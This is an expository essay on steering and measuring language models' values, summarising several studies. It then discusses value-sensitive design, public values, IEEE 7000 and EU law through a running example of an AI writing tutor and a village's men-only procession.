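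Training can make that behaviour more dependable. In Modular Pluralism, a general model works with several models trained on different communities, and another model summarises their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several perspectives by itself. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) extends the adjustable kind to organisations, each of which may want a model to follow its own policy.

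Ordinary training can make a model worse at giving answers in the same proportions as people do. Sorensen and colleagues used survey answers from several countries to compare models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After this training, the models were further from people's answers in every comparison. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means identical distributions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest this happens because learning to predict text rewards a model for matching how often people say things, while training on preferences doesn't. These models are now old, but that explanation may still apply.

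A developer that tests a model against many people's ratings also has to combine them. Sorensen and colleagues propose scoring each reply with a formula in which a number α controls how much the least satisfied people count:

$$w^{1-\alpha} = \frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + j_2^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}$$

Here *w* is the reply's score, each *j* is one person's rating and *n* is the number of people. With α at 0 the score is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest rating. At α = 1, the geometric mean replaces the formula. Suppose three parents give a reply about the procession 5 points each and a member of a procession family gives it 1. A second reply gets 3.5 from all four. With α at 0, the first reply scores higher, 4 to 3.5. With α at 1, it scores lower, 3.3 to 3.5. Using the formula assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's, and someone has to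 choose α.

### Measuring what else changes

Steering a model towards one value can also shift its other values. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, February 2026) presents a method for measuring this.

A language model first wrote 264 everyday scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics, such as family, religion and work. In one American scene, a stay-at-home father makes pancakes while his wife rushes to get ready for work. For each scene, the model then wrote two actions for each of 56 specific values, one expressing the value and one suppressing it. The 56 values are grouped under Schwartz's ten. In the pancake scene, pouring on plenty of maple syrup expresses hedonism, and making the children's pancakes while going without coffee suppresses it. In total, the model produced 264 × 56 × 2 = 29,568 items.

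A model under test rates each action from 1 to 5, and Chen and Shen convert the rating to a score from -1 to 1. They reverse the sign if the action suppresses the value, so approving of the syrup and disapproving of the sacrifice both raise hedonism. After averaging, they compare the scores before and after steering. The change in the target value is the gain. For any other value *w*, they define the gain-normalised deviation as

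$$\text{deviation}(w) = \frac{\text{average shift in } w}{|\text{gain in the target}|}$$

If steering raises tradition by 0.40 and lowers self-direction by 0.10, the deviation for self-direction is -0.10 / 0.40 = -0.25. The model loses a quarter of a point of self-direction for each point of tradition it gains. A second method might raise tradition by 0.10 and lower self-direction by 0.05. The loss is smaller, but the deviation is -0.05 / 0.10 = -0.50, so the model loses twice as much self-direction per point of tradition gained.

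The measure becomes unreliable when the gain is close to zero. One gain in the study was 0.02, so an accidental shift of the same size in any other value would produce a deviation of 1 or -1. Chen and Shen define the measure but don't tabulate it for any value, so their paper doesn't show how large the deviations typically are.

### Steering that worked, and steering that backfired

Chen and Shen tried to strengthen security and weaken power, hedonism and stimulation as values in DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each prompt defined the target value and showed two, four or eight sample decisions. The table gives the gains with eight sample decisions.

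| Target | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen security | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Weaken power | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Weaken hedonism | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Weaken stimulation | 0.51 | -0.14 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The paper's formula should give a negative gain for a value that steering has weakened. But Chen and Shen mark every negative gain as a failure, so they appear to have reversed the sign for the three values they wanted to weaken. If so, GPT-4o-mini favoured stimulation more after being shown examples of people rejecting that value. The same thing happened with two and four examples.

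Training produced a clearer failure. Chen and Shen trained Qwen to favour security, but its security score fell by an average of 0.118 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.148 with DPO. Prompts had raised the same model's score by 0.12 to 0.16, so developers cannot assume that training will strengthen a value just because prompting does.

Neither training method was better for every value. Fine-tuning produced an average gain of 0.253 on stimulation, compared with 0.081 for DPO. On power, DPO produced a gain of 0.093, while fine-tuning moved the score slightly in the wrong direction.

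Steering can achieve its target and still make a model less helpful. In one scene, families queue at a crowded health fair. Before steering, a model's response was to guide families to the services and watch their children. After steering against power, its response was to wait quietly and let them manage by themselves. Chen and Shen picked this example because the change was large, so it doesn't show how often this happens. An AI writing tutor trained not to impose its views could similarly stop correcting mistakes.

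### What the study can say about tradition and self-direction

Chen and Shen steered four values, but not tradition or self-direction. An additional experiment in the appendix, which steered benevolence and universalism, didn't cover either value. The appendix also charts how changes in each pair of the ten values went together, but it uses colours without printing the numbers. The paper names tradition, conformity and security as values whose changes often went together with changes in others, but it doesn't report whether tradition rose or fell, or by how much.

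Even a precise figure would need interpretation, because the study's definition of tradition includes being humble, moderate, devout and detached as well as respecting tradition. A model that only became more humble would therefore count as more traditional.

Chen and Shen also calculate a single score for how closely changes in all ten values are connected. Across the test scenes, they correlate the change in each value with the change in every other and arrange the results in a ten-by-ten table, *R*. They define the score as

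$$\text{system-level tax} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

The numerator is the square root of the sum of all 100 squared entries. Ten of the entries lie on the diagonal, where each value is correlated with itself, so they all equal 1. The sum is therefore at least 10, the numerator is at least √10, and the score is at least 1. Yet the reported scores range from about 0.09 to 0.16.

Chen and Shen must have used a different formula from the one they printed. Their charts leave out the diagonal, so their score may leave it out too. If the score is a kind of average of the remaining correlations, 0.12 means changes in different values were only weakly related.

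The test set has about 80 scenes, and two unrelated sets of 80 numbers typically show a correlation of about 0.11, positive or negative, by chance. If Chen and Shen correlated the changes scene by scene, most of their scores are close to what ten unrelated values would produce. They resampled the scenes and found the scores stable, but chance correlations can also be stable, and they report no comparison with chance. Repeating the analysis with randomly shuffled changes would show whether the scores are higher than chance would produce.

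The scenes are another weak point. Twenty-seven people checked a sample of 54 items. They rated the actions 4.20 out of 5 for expressing the intended value, but rated the scenes only 3.24 for cultural grounding and 2.97 for not pushing the reader towards one answer.

For the homework company, the study is more useful for its method than for its figures. The company could steer its own model towards tradition, then measure the change in self-direction on scenes that people from the village wrote.

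### Fitting a model to one person's values

A developer can use each user's own priorities as the target instead of setting one target for everyone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested this in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (November 2026). They used questionnaires from 959 Americans that measured 19 values in a refined version of Schwartz's theory, and chose 152 of these profiles to be as different from one another as possible. They also had language models write 1,501 dilemmas in which two values conflict.

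For each dilemma, a language model scores every value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this by the user's centred score for the value and steers towards the two values with the highest products. Suppose a user asks about carrying the statue, and her centred scores are 1.2 for tradition, 0.8 for caring and 0.3 for self-directed thought. If the model scores the relevance of these values as 1, 0.5 and 1, the products are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The system steers towards tradition and caring and leaves out self-directed thought, although it is relevant and the user rates it above her own average.

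Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared several ways of using the profiles. One was activation steering, which adds a pattern associated with a value to the model's internal calculations while it writes. Another used DPO to train a small set of extra parameters for each value. A language model then rated which values each reply expressed. The table shows how closely these ratings matched the order of the user's priorities (1 would be a perfect match) and how a second model rated each reply's logic.

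| Method, with Llama-3.1-8B | Match with the user's priorities | Logic, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, ethnicity and party | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Two most relevant values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| The same prompt with activation steering | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| The same prompt with DPO | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details added almost nothing, which is a further reason not to set the assistant's behaviour by group. Giving the model only the relevant values worked better than giving it the whole profile. The prompt listing the selected values also included relevant ones that mattered less to the user, and removing those made the match worse.

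The methods helped people on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B, the strongest method raised the match from 0.18 to 0.64 for people who put tradition first, and from 0.07 to 0.58 for those who put self-directed thought first. The match was poorer for people who put dominance first, perhaps because the model's cautious and friendly defaults work against that value.

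Human readers noticed a much smaller effect. Fifty-one people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. The values that the prompt targeted scored 4.62, compared with 4.44 in ordinary replies, a difference of 0.19 before rounding. The readers saw only replies from the prompt-based method, so the evidence for the stronger effects of DPO and activation steering on values comes only from the language model's ratings. Those ratings correlated moderately with people's (0.48).

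Readers also rated the logic of the personalised replies higher than the automatic judge did. Readers gave the DPO replies 3.88 for logic and ordinary replies 4.10. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge gave some replies lower scores because of their values rather than their reasoning.

The method is poorly suited to encouraging independent thought, because the prompts required every model to take a clear side and recommend one course of action. In one dilemma, a user must choose between a funded artistic residency and staying home to help elderly neighbours and a sister with newborn twins. The ordinary model recommended staying, while the personalised versions recommended the residency because the user's profile gave high priority to achievement and self-direction. Each version told the user what to do, even when it was meant to promote deciding for oneself. A system built to encourage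 independent thought might have asked who could take over the neighbours' medication deliveries.

Matching someone's profile doesn't guarantee matching her priorities in a particular case, since predicting people's choices from such profiles worked little better than guessing in the Re3Culture data. Poole and Jahanbakhsh weren't trying to predict choices, though. They warn that advice fitted to a person's values is likely to be more persuasive, which a company could use to influence her, and that such profiles are sensitive data that need consent she can withdraw.

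Value dilemmas are common enough in requests for advice to matter. In 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's classifier found 92 requests for personal advice, and 23 of these involved a conflict between values.

### Why tradition may be harder to move

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues, whose analysis of the World Values Survey sorted people into five types, used the same data to study models. They put 242 survey questions to each of 106 models in each of 625 invented situations, about 150,000 queries per model, and mapped the answers onto Schwartz's ten values.

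The models' answers varied less than people's and favoured different values. Nine of the 12 commercial models in the main table most resembled the rarest human type, which made up 10.5% of respondents and scored high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Of the 22 models listed, 12 had self-direction among their top three values and none had tradition.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the least resource-intensive way to change each value. They tested prompts first, then having the model reason step by step, then training. If none of these moved a value far enough, they concluded that only further pre-training, on large amounts of text, would work. In both models they tested, a prompt was enough to shift self-direction. Shifting tradition required training in Llama 3.2 and further pre-training in Qwen 2.5.

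Fourteen of these 20 recommendations held when checked on different data, including both about tradition. The method had assigned five values to training, but tradition was the only one that needed it. Prompts were enough for 17 of the 20 combinations, so always recommending a prompt would have been right more often than the method was.

The recommendations are also based on the size of a shift and not its direction, and Chen and Shen's failures show why direction matters. In a separate demonstration, Zhang and colleagues moved four values in the intended direction, including an increase in tradition. Their text and table are inconsistent about whether power in Qwen needs a prompt or training, so the exact levels deserve some caution.

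If the result for tradition holds for newer models, telling the homework assistant to "value tradition" might have little effect. But the company only needs the assistant to describe customs accurately, and a model can describe the procession correctly while giving untraditional answers to every survey question.

### Making models choose

A model, like a person, can rate every value highly. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) avoided this with a Q-sort, a method in which people arrange statements in columns of fixed size. The sort used 140 moral statements and nine columns, and only eight statements could go in the highest column.

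Thirty-five people living in 22 countries completed the task. Their arrangements fell into three main viewpoints, which the researchers called empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Twelve models each ranked the same statements 20 times, and the researchers converted the rankings into columns.

The models' priorities only weakly resembled the human ones. On two measures where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best scores were 0.37 and 0.18. Newer models weren't consistently closer to the human priorities. GPT-5.1 scored 0.37 on the first measure with the least random setting, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.19.

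Part of the mismatch may come from the method. The human structure describes how different people disagree, whereas a model's structure comes from small variations between its repeated attempts. Two Qwen models gave identical answers every time, so the researchers couldn't calculate a structure for them. A simpler comparison of each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints avoids this problem, but its results were also weak, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33.

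Rewording the instructions also had a large effect. When the researchers paraphrased them for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated with each other at only 0.10 in one setting and 0.30 in another. These figures are rough because each wording was run only three times. Still, a company could hardly base a claim about its assistant's values on a ranking that changes this much with the phrasing.

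### Stated values and actual replies

Even a stable questionnaire score wouldn't show whether a model acts on the values it states. Zheng and colleagues say they haven't tested whether differences in their rankings predict behaviour, and they cite 2025 work by Shen and colleagues showing that models' stated values may not match what they do in a given situation. Yamani and colleagues found a similar mismatch when language models ranked software requirements. Chen and Shen's items are closer to real situations than a questionnaire is, but their main scores still come from a model's ratings of actions, not its own actions.

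Correct outputs can also be misleading. *Whose Alignment?* examined whether models follow an organisation's policy when making decisions. In one field, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions but differed greatly in how well they followed the policy. Similarly, two writing tutors might both ask a pupil why the men-only rule seems unfair, although one has learned to ask for reasons and the other to ask a question whenever the word "unfair" appears. They would get the same score unless the test included a pupil who used a different word, such as "stupid".

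The evidence therefore suggests a gap, but doesn't show how large it is for a given model or value. The homework company could measure the gap for its own tutor by running the model with and without the instruction about customs, on both the survey portraits and the tests it has already written for the tutor's replies. If the instruction raised the tradition score but didn't change the number of factual errors about customs, the company would know to ignore the score. If errors fell, the instruction would have worked, even if the score stayed the same.

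The company should send each request several times and in several wordings. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to predict which emoji belonged with a tweet, repeating each question five times with randomness set low. More than half the questions got inconsistent answers. A tutor that describes the procession correctly once may get it wrong for the next pupil, so the company should pass a custom only if the tutor describes it correctly every time.

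## Who decides which public values count, and how the decision is kept under review

Tests can show that the writing tutor follows the values the company chose, but not that the company chose well or had the authority to choose. OpenAI's own staff decided to turn down two rule changes that many participants in its study supported. The homework company also makes such decisions itself, on a smaller scale.

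Suppose the pupil's village council writes to the company. It has polled the villagers, and 85% of them, including most of the women, want only men to carry the saint's statue. When a few women once tried to join the bearers, their neighbours stopped greeting them, and one family moved away. The council asks the company to stop the tutor from helping pupils at the village school with essays against the rule.

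### What people value and what is valuable

The poll is evidence of what the villagers value, but it doesn't show that the rule is worth keeping. *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments* (Jacobs and Huldtgren, 2018) warns designers against the naturalistic fallacy, which here means concluding that people should hold a value because they do hold it. A poll can still help the company decide what to do if the company also accepts that people should usually get what they want in matters that concern only themselves, but this is a moral principle that a poll can't supply.

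Van de Poel therefore holds that designers can't simply accept the values people express and should look for the values that there are reasons to pursue. In slides published by the Dutch professional association KNVI, he adds that stakeholders may overlook some values, so scrutiny can add values to a list as well as remove them. For example, the village council's poll had no question about how people treated the women who tried to carry the statue.

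Van de Poel suggests that people examine the values together, in a collective moral deliberation, rather than leaving this to designers or their clients alone. If asked for their reasons, the villagers might say that the procession connects them with their grandparents. That is a good reason to keep the procession and to have the tutor describe it accurately, but it hardly justifies denying a pupil help with her argument. The company could accept the villagers' reason and still refuse the council's request.

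Deciding who takes part is difficult. The women whom the neighbours shunned may stay at home or keep quiet if the deliberation is held in the village hall, but if it is held at the company's office, people who have never seen the procession will judge it.

### The missing ethical theory

People who examine values also need some standard to judge them by. In 2011, Manders-Huits objected that value-sensitive design doesn't provide one. In a passage that Jacobs and Huldtgren quote, she says it has no method for "distinguishing genuine moral values from mere preferences, wishes, and whims". Borning and Muller made a related complaint in 2012, that researchers who use value-sensitive design often hide their own moral assumptions behind an impersonal style and so claim more authority than they have.

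Friedman and Hendry deliberately left ethical theory out of value-sensitive design. According to *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026), they argue that moral philosophers disagree and that a method without an official theory can adapt to different fields. Van Wynsberghe, for example, combined it with care ethics to design robots for healthcare. Friedman and her colleagues instead offer a list of thirteen values as a starting point, including privacy, trust, autonomy and calmness. The list omits tradition, so a team that relied on it could design a writing tutor with pupils' autonomy in mind and never consider the families who keep the procession.

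Van de Poel notes that critics have also made a seemingly opposite complaint, that the approach assumes too many universal values. He thinks both complaints arise because designers have to work while people disagree about values and are unsure what is right. In that situation, he considers it undesirable for the whole approach to commit to one moral theory.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants every designer to adopt the same theory, but it helps the company less. The company still has to explain why it treats the pupil's wish to argue as a moral matter and the council's wish for quiet as a preference.

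Jacobs and Huldtgren recommend middle-level principles, such as respect for autonomy, which followers of Kant and utilitarians can both accept for different reasons. They think grand theories are too abstract to settle particular cases, and that reasoning from one case to another requires a principle to show which similarities matter. Each middle-level principle creates an obligation that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. Examples of this approach include Beauchamp and Childress's four principles for medicine (respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice) and the capability approach, which judges arrangements by what they enable people to do and be. Jacobs and Huldtgren let designers choose any such theory that can justify its demands and that people without training in philosophy can use.

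Respect for autonomy favours helping the pupil in the case of the council's request. It is less clear what avoiding harm requires, because if she reads her essay aloud in the village, neighbours may shun her too. One reviewer might conclude that the tutor should just help, and another that it should first ask who will read the essay. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the objection that people can weigh the same principles differently. But both reviewers would have to say which principles they weighed, and the council could then dispute their reasoning. The company should publish its principles for the same reason.

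### The right of those affected to decide

Experts who choose values on behalf of the people affected can wrong them even by choosing well, just as a doctor can wrong a patient by picking the best treatment without asking. Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, object to designers or funders choosing values paternalistically, and to ready-made lists of supposedly universal values, arguing that ethical choices involve people's autonomy and self-determination. Following the economist Amartya Sen's version of the capability approach, they want as many interested stakeholders as possible to choose and rank the values through public debate. Yetim (2011), in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, had earlier drawn on discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is justified only if everyone it affects could accept it in free discussion.

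Cenci and Cawthorne illustrate their argument with a drone that the humanitarian organisation WeRobotics used to carry medical supplies and blood samples between the city of Pucallpa and a remote village in Peru's Amazon. They identified the values behind the original drone, then redesigned it to fit those values better. The case shows how designers can build values into a machine, but it doesn't test whether public debate would have produced a better design. Cenci and Cawthorne also note that funders and public authorities often decide how people use a product, whatever its designers intended. In the tutor's case, an education authority might have more influence than any engineer.

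By the democratic argument, the villagers have a strong claim to decide how to run their procession, because they live with the result, but a much weaker claim to decide what a pupil may argue. She is one of the people most affected and is too young to vote. The women who were shunned could vote, but they were outnumbered. A democrat could therefore refuse the council's request without claiming to know better than the villagers, and could add that a village can't reconsider a rule fairly if its young people never learn to make the case against it.

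### Rights as limits on the majority

On another view, some matters are not for a majority to decide. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, meaning that they normally override what most people prefer. A right to express an unpopular opinion would be worth little if people who disliked the opinion could vote to remove the right. On this view, it doesn't matter whether 85% or 99% of the villagers support the council.

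The families have rights too, including the right to practise their religion. The pupil's freedom to criticise the procession doesn't oblige the families to change it or the tutor to agree with her. Rights rule out some designs but leave other choices open, such as whether the tutor should explain what the procession means before it helps with the essay.

A private company's obligations under human rights are also less clear. Human rights law mainly binds states, and a company that declines to help with an essay hasn't stopped anyone from writing it. A state school that asks the company to block the essay's topic comes closer to censorship.

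All four approaches give the company grounds to refuse the ban, so it doesn't have to settle which of them is correct. They would differ if the council made a milder request, that villagers write the account of the procession that the tutor gives to pupils. This wouldn't violate anyone's rights, and the democratic view supports it. Under moral scrutiny, the company would check whether the account mentions the women who tried to join in, and a principle of justice might require the account to mention them. The company could let the villagers write the account but insist that some of those women help write it.

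The women still can't carry the statue, whatever the company decides. Van de Poel discusses the criticism that focusing too much on technology can lead designers to work on the problems they can solve and neglect the real ones. It applies here because a better tutor may help the villagers argue about their rule, but only they can change it.

### Public values as a consensus

The company might avoid judging each community's values by starting from those that nearly everyone in the country shares. The policy scholar Barry Bozeman calls these public values, and defines them as those on which there is consensus about what rights and benefits citizens should have, what they owe to one another and to the state, and which principles governments and policies should follow. Freedom of speech is a public value because it is about what everyone is owed. Schwartz's questionnaires instead measure personal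 values such as self-direction, which is about how a person wants to live.

In *What Do We Want From AI?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), John P. Nelson argues that public values should guide AI. He cites a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens conducted by Bozeman, with whom he has written a book. Over 90% supported gender equality, religious freedom, free speech, physical liberty, personal safety and equal civil rights. Over 80% supported protecting minority interests, access to health care, economic opportunity and privacy.

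Nelson thinks these values are a better basis for AI policy than the principles in AI ethics guidelines, because they emerged from long political struggle and compromise and change slowly. He and Bozeman assess new technologies against a list of nine values, including civil liberties, equal rights, public safety and environmental health. Nelson wants regulators, judges and company boards to use such lists, and he wants engineers to work with citizens when developing a system. He sees only a limited role for polls, because opinions about a new technology can change quickly. He prefers deliberative events where people learn about the technology and discuss it before stating their priorities.

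Nelson criticizes the ethics guidelines because everyone supports fairness in the abstract but disagrees about what is fair. His own proposal has the same weakness. Gender equality and freedom of religion each have more than 90% support in Bozeman's survey, yet they conflict in the case of the procession. Nelson accepts that people disagree about what public values mean in particular contexts, and he expects politics to produce areas of agreement over time. The tutor can't wait for that agreement as a legislature can, because it has to answer pupils now.

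It is also unclear which public has to agree. Nelson expects more goals to pass the 90% mark in smaller jurisdictions, and in the village, support for the men-only rule almost reaches it. The country may agree on gender equality while the village agrees on the procession, and Bozeman's definition gives no way to choose between them. The support for protecting minority interests is more useful here because it means that most people accept some limits on what a majority may do. Those limits would protect the shunned women in the village, as well as families who keep the procession in a city where few people do.

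Even a national consensus shows only what people value, which may not be what they should value. Most countries once agreed that women should not vote. Van de Poel says in the KNVI slides that relying on an authoritative list of values also risks the naturalistic fallacy, though such a list may reflect a legitimate consensus in society. The company can reasonably treat public values as a strong starting point and require a good argument before departing from them.

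### A formal process: IEEE 7000

The main formal process for making such decisions is set out in a standard, IEEE 7000-2021. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, approved it in June 2021. Two international standards organisations adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Value-based engineering is the method built around this standard.

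Sarah Spiekermann, vice-chair of the group that wrote the IEEE 7000 standard, describes its history in *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022). The group had 34 members and worked for five years. Seventy-seven experts took part in the final ballot, and 93% approved the standard. The contributors were self-selected volunteers, so the standard has expert support but no democratic mandate.

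Spiekermann says that the standard guides developers in making products compatible with the ethical values of the communities that use them. The group also sought to respect human rights frameworks and regional laws. The village council could appeal to the aim of matching community values, while the shunned women could appeal to the aim of respecting human rights and regional laws.

To find the relevant values, a team asks three questions. The utilitarian question is how the system would benefit or harm everyone affected. The virtue ethics question is how it would affect people's character, for example whether years of using the tutor would make a pupil more curious or lazier. The duty ethics question is which duties are at stake. The standard also recommends drawing on local ethical and spiritual traditions. Having moral theories to work with partly addresses Manders-Huits's criticism, but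 the three theories can give different answers, and the team still has to rank the results.

The table applies the process to the writing tutor. The approvals in the last column are a suggestion for the homework company, not a rule from the standard.

| Stage | What the team does | For the writing tutor | Who could approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the context | Describes how people will use the system, whom it affects and which outside partners it depends on | Lists pupils, teachers, people who keep customs, and the supplier of the language model | The product manager and a teacher from outside the company |
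| Eliciting and ranking values | Asks the moral questions, then groups the answers under values and ranks them | Interviews the procession families and the women who tried to join the bearers | The chief executive, who publishes the ranking and the reasons |
| Deriving ethical value requirements | Turns the ranked values into technical and organisational requirements | Writes the accuracy tests and arranges the yearly review | The head of engineering, and custom-keepers for descriptions of their custom |
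| Risk-based design | Looks for ways the system could breach a requirement and adds safeguards | Plans for a new model that invents details about a rite | The head of engineering, after an outside tester has tried to cause the breach |
| Keeping the value register | Records the values, the priorities and what happened in use | Records the council's request and why the company refused it | The chief executive, with an auditor checking the record |

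The standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022), defines key roles for the project team. According to its introduction, the process works best when top managers are involved and take responsibility for the product. Stakeholders take part, but the organisation communicates with "selected stakeholders". A company can therefore follow the process carefully and still control both who takes part and what it finally decides.

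An article in the September 2022 issue of IEEE Technology and Society Magazine describes a voice assistant that could either encourage mental toughness and discipline or offer closeness and compassion. The article says this choice affects society once many people use the assistant. It says innovation teams with a great sense of responsibility should decide, and it doesn't give the decision to the people who will talk to the assistant.

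According to *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the field, Manders-Huits and Zimmer suggested adding a "values advocate" to the design team, who would identify values and build them into the product. For the tutor, the advocate could speak up for the shunned women when nobody else on the team had thought of them. But an advocate employed by the company can still lose an argument with its sales department. Spiekermann reports that many members of the standard's working group said engineers lacked the time or autonomy to work on values.

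The value register does more than any other part of the process to keep decisions open. According to another passage in the September 2022 issue, it records how the team ranked value-based features against other features, and whether the system had the intended effects in practice. If it didn't, or if people discover an unexpected value, the team can derive new requirements and repeat the risk analysis. The company could use the register to show the council which evidence would change its decision.

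### What is known about the results

Evidence that the standard improves products is still limited. Spiekermann, who helped write the standard, said in a launch statement carried by the trade publication I-Connect007 that test users had identified ten issues per person. She took this as a sign of fewer project risks and more innovation. The count shows that the questions prompted people to think, but not that the issues were important or that anyone fixed them.

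The City of Vienna is the best-known public user. *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design*, from WU Vienna, where Spiekermann works, reports that the city made the standard part of its strategy. In October 2024, the city announced that it would use value-based engineering to improve mein.wien, its online portal for residents, and that it aimed for at least one certification. WU Vienna also says that Austria's standards body certified 43 professionals in the method within nine months of launching a programme, and that it has itself trained more than 250 students since 2021. These figures show growing interest, but they do not measure whether residents find the portal fairer or easier to use.

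Vienna has also tested CertifAIEd, a separate IEEE scheme, on an AI system that sorts incoming customer requests. The IEEE Standards Association's *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics* calls that application successful and lists accountability and transparency as the principles involved. Vienna's experience with CertifAIEd isn't evidence about IEEE 7000, which covers the whole process of designing a system.

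A company can ignore IEEE 7000, because using the standard is voluntary. IEEE states that it doesn't test or verify the soundness of the judgements in its standards. IEEE 7000 also gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness or privacy, so a team that has completed every stage still has to work out how to train the model.

### What laws and international agreements require

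UNESCO's member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It calls for more than most laws require, including human oversight, the participation of different stakeholders in governing AI, and respect for cultural diversity throughout an AI system's life. But it addresses governments, which apply it voluntarily, so the village council couldn't use it to sue the company.

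The European Union's AI Act of 2024 binds companies that offer AI systems in the EU, although its duties take effect in stages. It contains much less about culture. Its preamble lists cultural diversity among principles that help interpret the law but create no duties by themselves.

The Act protects autonomy mainly against serious interference. It bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It has a similar ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age. An AI tutor that writes a pupil's whole essay does little to help her think independently, but it would be unlikely to breach either ban.

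The Act imposes stricter duties, including human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these systems include those that evaluate what pupils have learned. A tutor that only helps with drafts may not be high-risk, but one that grades the essays probably is. The company should recheck the tutor's classification whenever it adds a feature.

The Act doesn't generally require companies to ask the public which values a system should promote. It encourages voluntary codes of conduct that include stakeholder participation. Public bodies must usually assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, which could oblige a state school to consider its pupils' freedom of expression. A company could therefore comply with the Act without speaking to any of the families that keep the procession. If the company wants them to have a say, it has to promise this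 itself, for instance in its contracts with schools.

### Reviewing the decision when values change

A decision that was right when the company made it may become wrong later. *Design for value change* (van de Poel, 2018) classifies the ways this can happen. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), a commentary that van de Poel co-wrote, illustrates five kinds of change. The last two columns apply them to the tutor.

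| Kind of change | Example from the commentary | Possible sign in the tutor's case | What the review should reopen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value in energy technology | Parents begin to value time in which children think without any AI | The list of values, starting with new interviews |
| An existing value becomes relevant | The noise of wind turbines made health relevant to their design | Pupils start telling the tutor about family quarrels over the procession, so their privacy needs more protection | The analysis of who is affected, then norms and tests for the added value |
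| Priorities change | Car designers gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians | Families give tradition more weight than before | The choice between designs, but not the minimum requirements |
| The meaning of a value changes | People came to see privacy mainly as control of data rather than of space | Villagers come to think that respecting a tradition includes letting young people reshape it | The conception of tradition and every norm that depends on it |
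| The specification changes | The EU outlawed battery cages | Women begin to carry the statue | The tutor's description of the procession and the tests that use it |

The amount of work a review involves depends on the kind of change. If women begin to carry the statue, the company may need an afternoon to correct the description and rerun the tests. If people come to understand tradition differently, the company may need to replace all the requirements for it, including some that the tutor passes easily.

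Van der Weij and colleagues suggest that designers watch for changes in public values using large surveys, such as the World Values Survey, and ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in written texts. Either source could indicate a change that hasn't happened. For example, the European Social Survey has just replaced its two items on tradition with one, so a different score in the next round may reflect the new wording. The company should confirm an apparent change with a repeated question or new interviews before it rewrites its rules.

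A real change in what people value may not be an improvement. Van der Weij and colleagues describe better reasons for revising moral values, including new information, new experiences and new moral problems. They also warn that social media can create a negative emotional climate in which people give more weight to security. Suppose support for the council rises to 95% after a month of angry posts about outsiders mocking the procession. The company should look into the mockery, because the tutor may have contributed to it, but the increase wouldn't strengthen the council's case for silencing the pupil.

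Some designs need less revision than others. Van der Weij and colleagues recommend technology that people can adapt or use in several ways, such as a tutor with settings that teachers can change. They also recommend "value robustness", choosing a design that remains good enough if people rank or understand the values differently. To find one, designers would score each option under several sets of values and pick the one with the highest average score.

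The three tutors from the earlier comparison show a problem with the average. Tutor A gives a full account of the custom and drafts the essay, Tutor B only asks questions, and Tutor C does some of each. Suppose tradition might deserve 40%, 60% or 70% of the weight.

| Tutor | Tradition 40% | Tradition 60% | Tradition 70% | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.27 | 2.6 |
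| B | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.30 | 2.9 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.57 | 3.4 |

Design C has the best average score, although it comes first under only one of the three weightings. With a weighted sum, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring each design once with the average weight, about 57% for tradition. The average therefore doesn't show how badly a design might do if priorities changed. The last column does, so a company that wants a design to stay good enough should use that column. C is best on both measures here, but with another set of designs the two measures might favor different ones.

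Designers seldom report going back to earlier decisions. Cociancig and Heuer reviewed 37 studies that applied value-sensitive design to AI, and only one reported repeating any phase of the work. Winkler and Spiekermann had earlier found such repetition in four of 17 projects on other technologies. Some teams may have revised their designs without reporting it, but the company shouldn't assume that a review will happen unless it is scheduled. It could set a yearly review date in its contracts with schools and let anyone the tutor affects ask for an earlier review, including the family that left the village.
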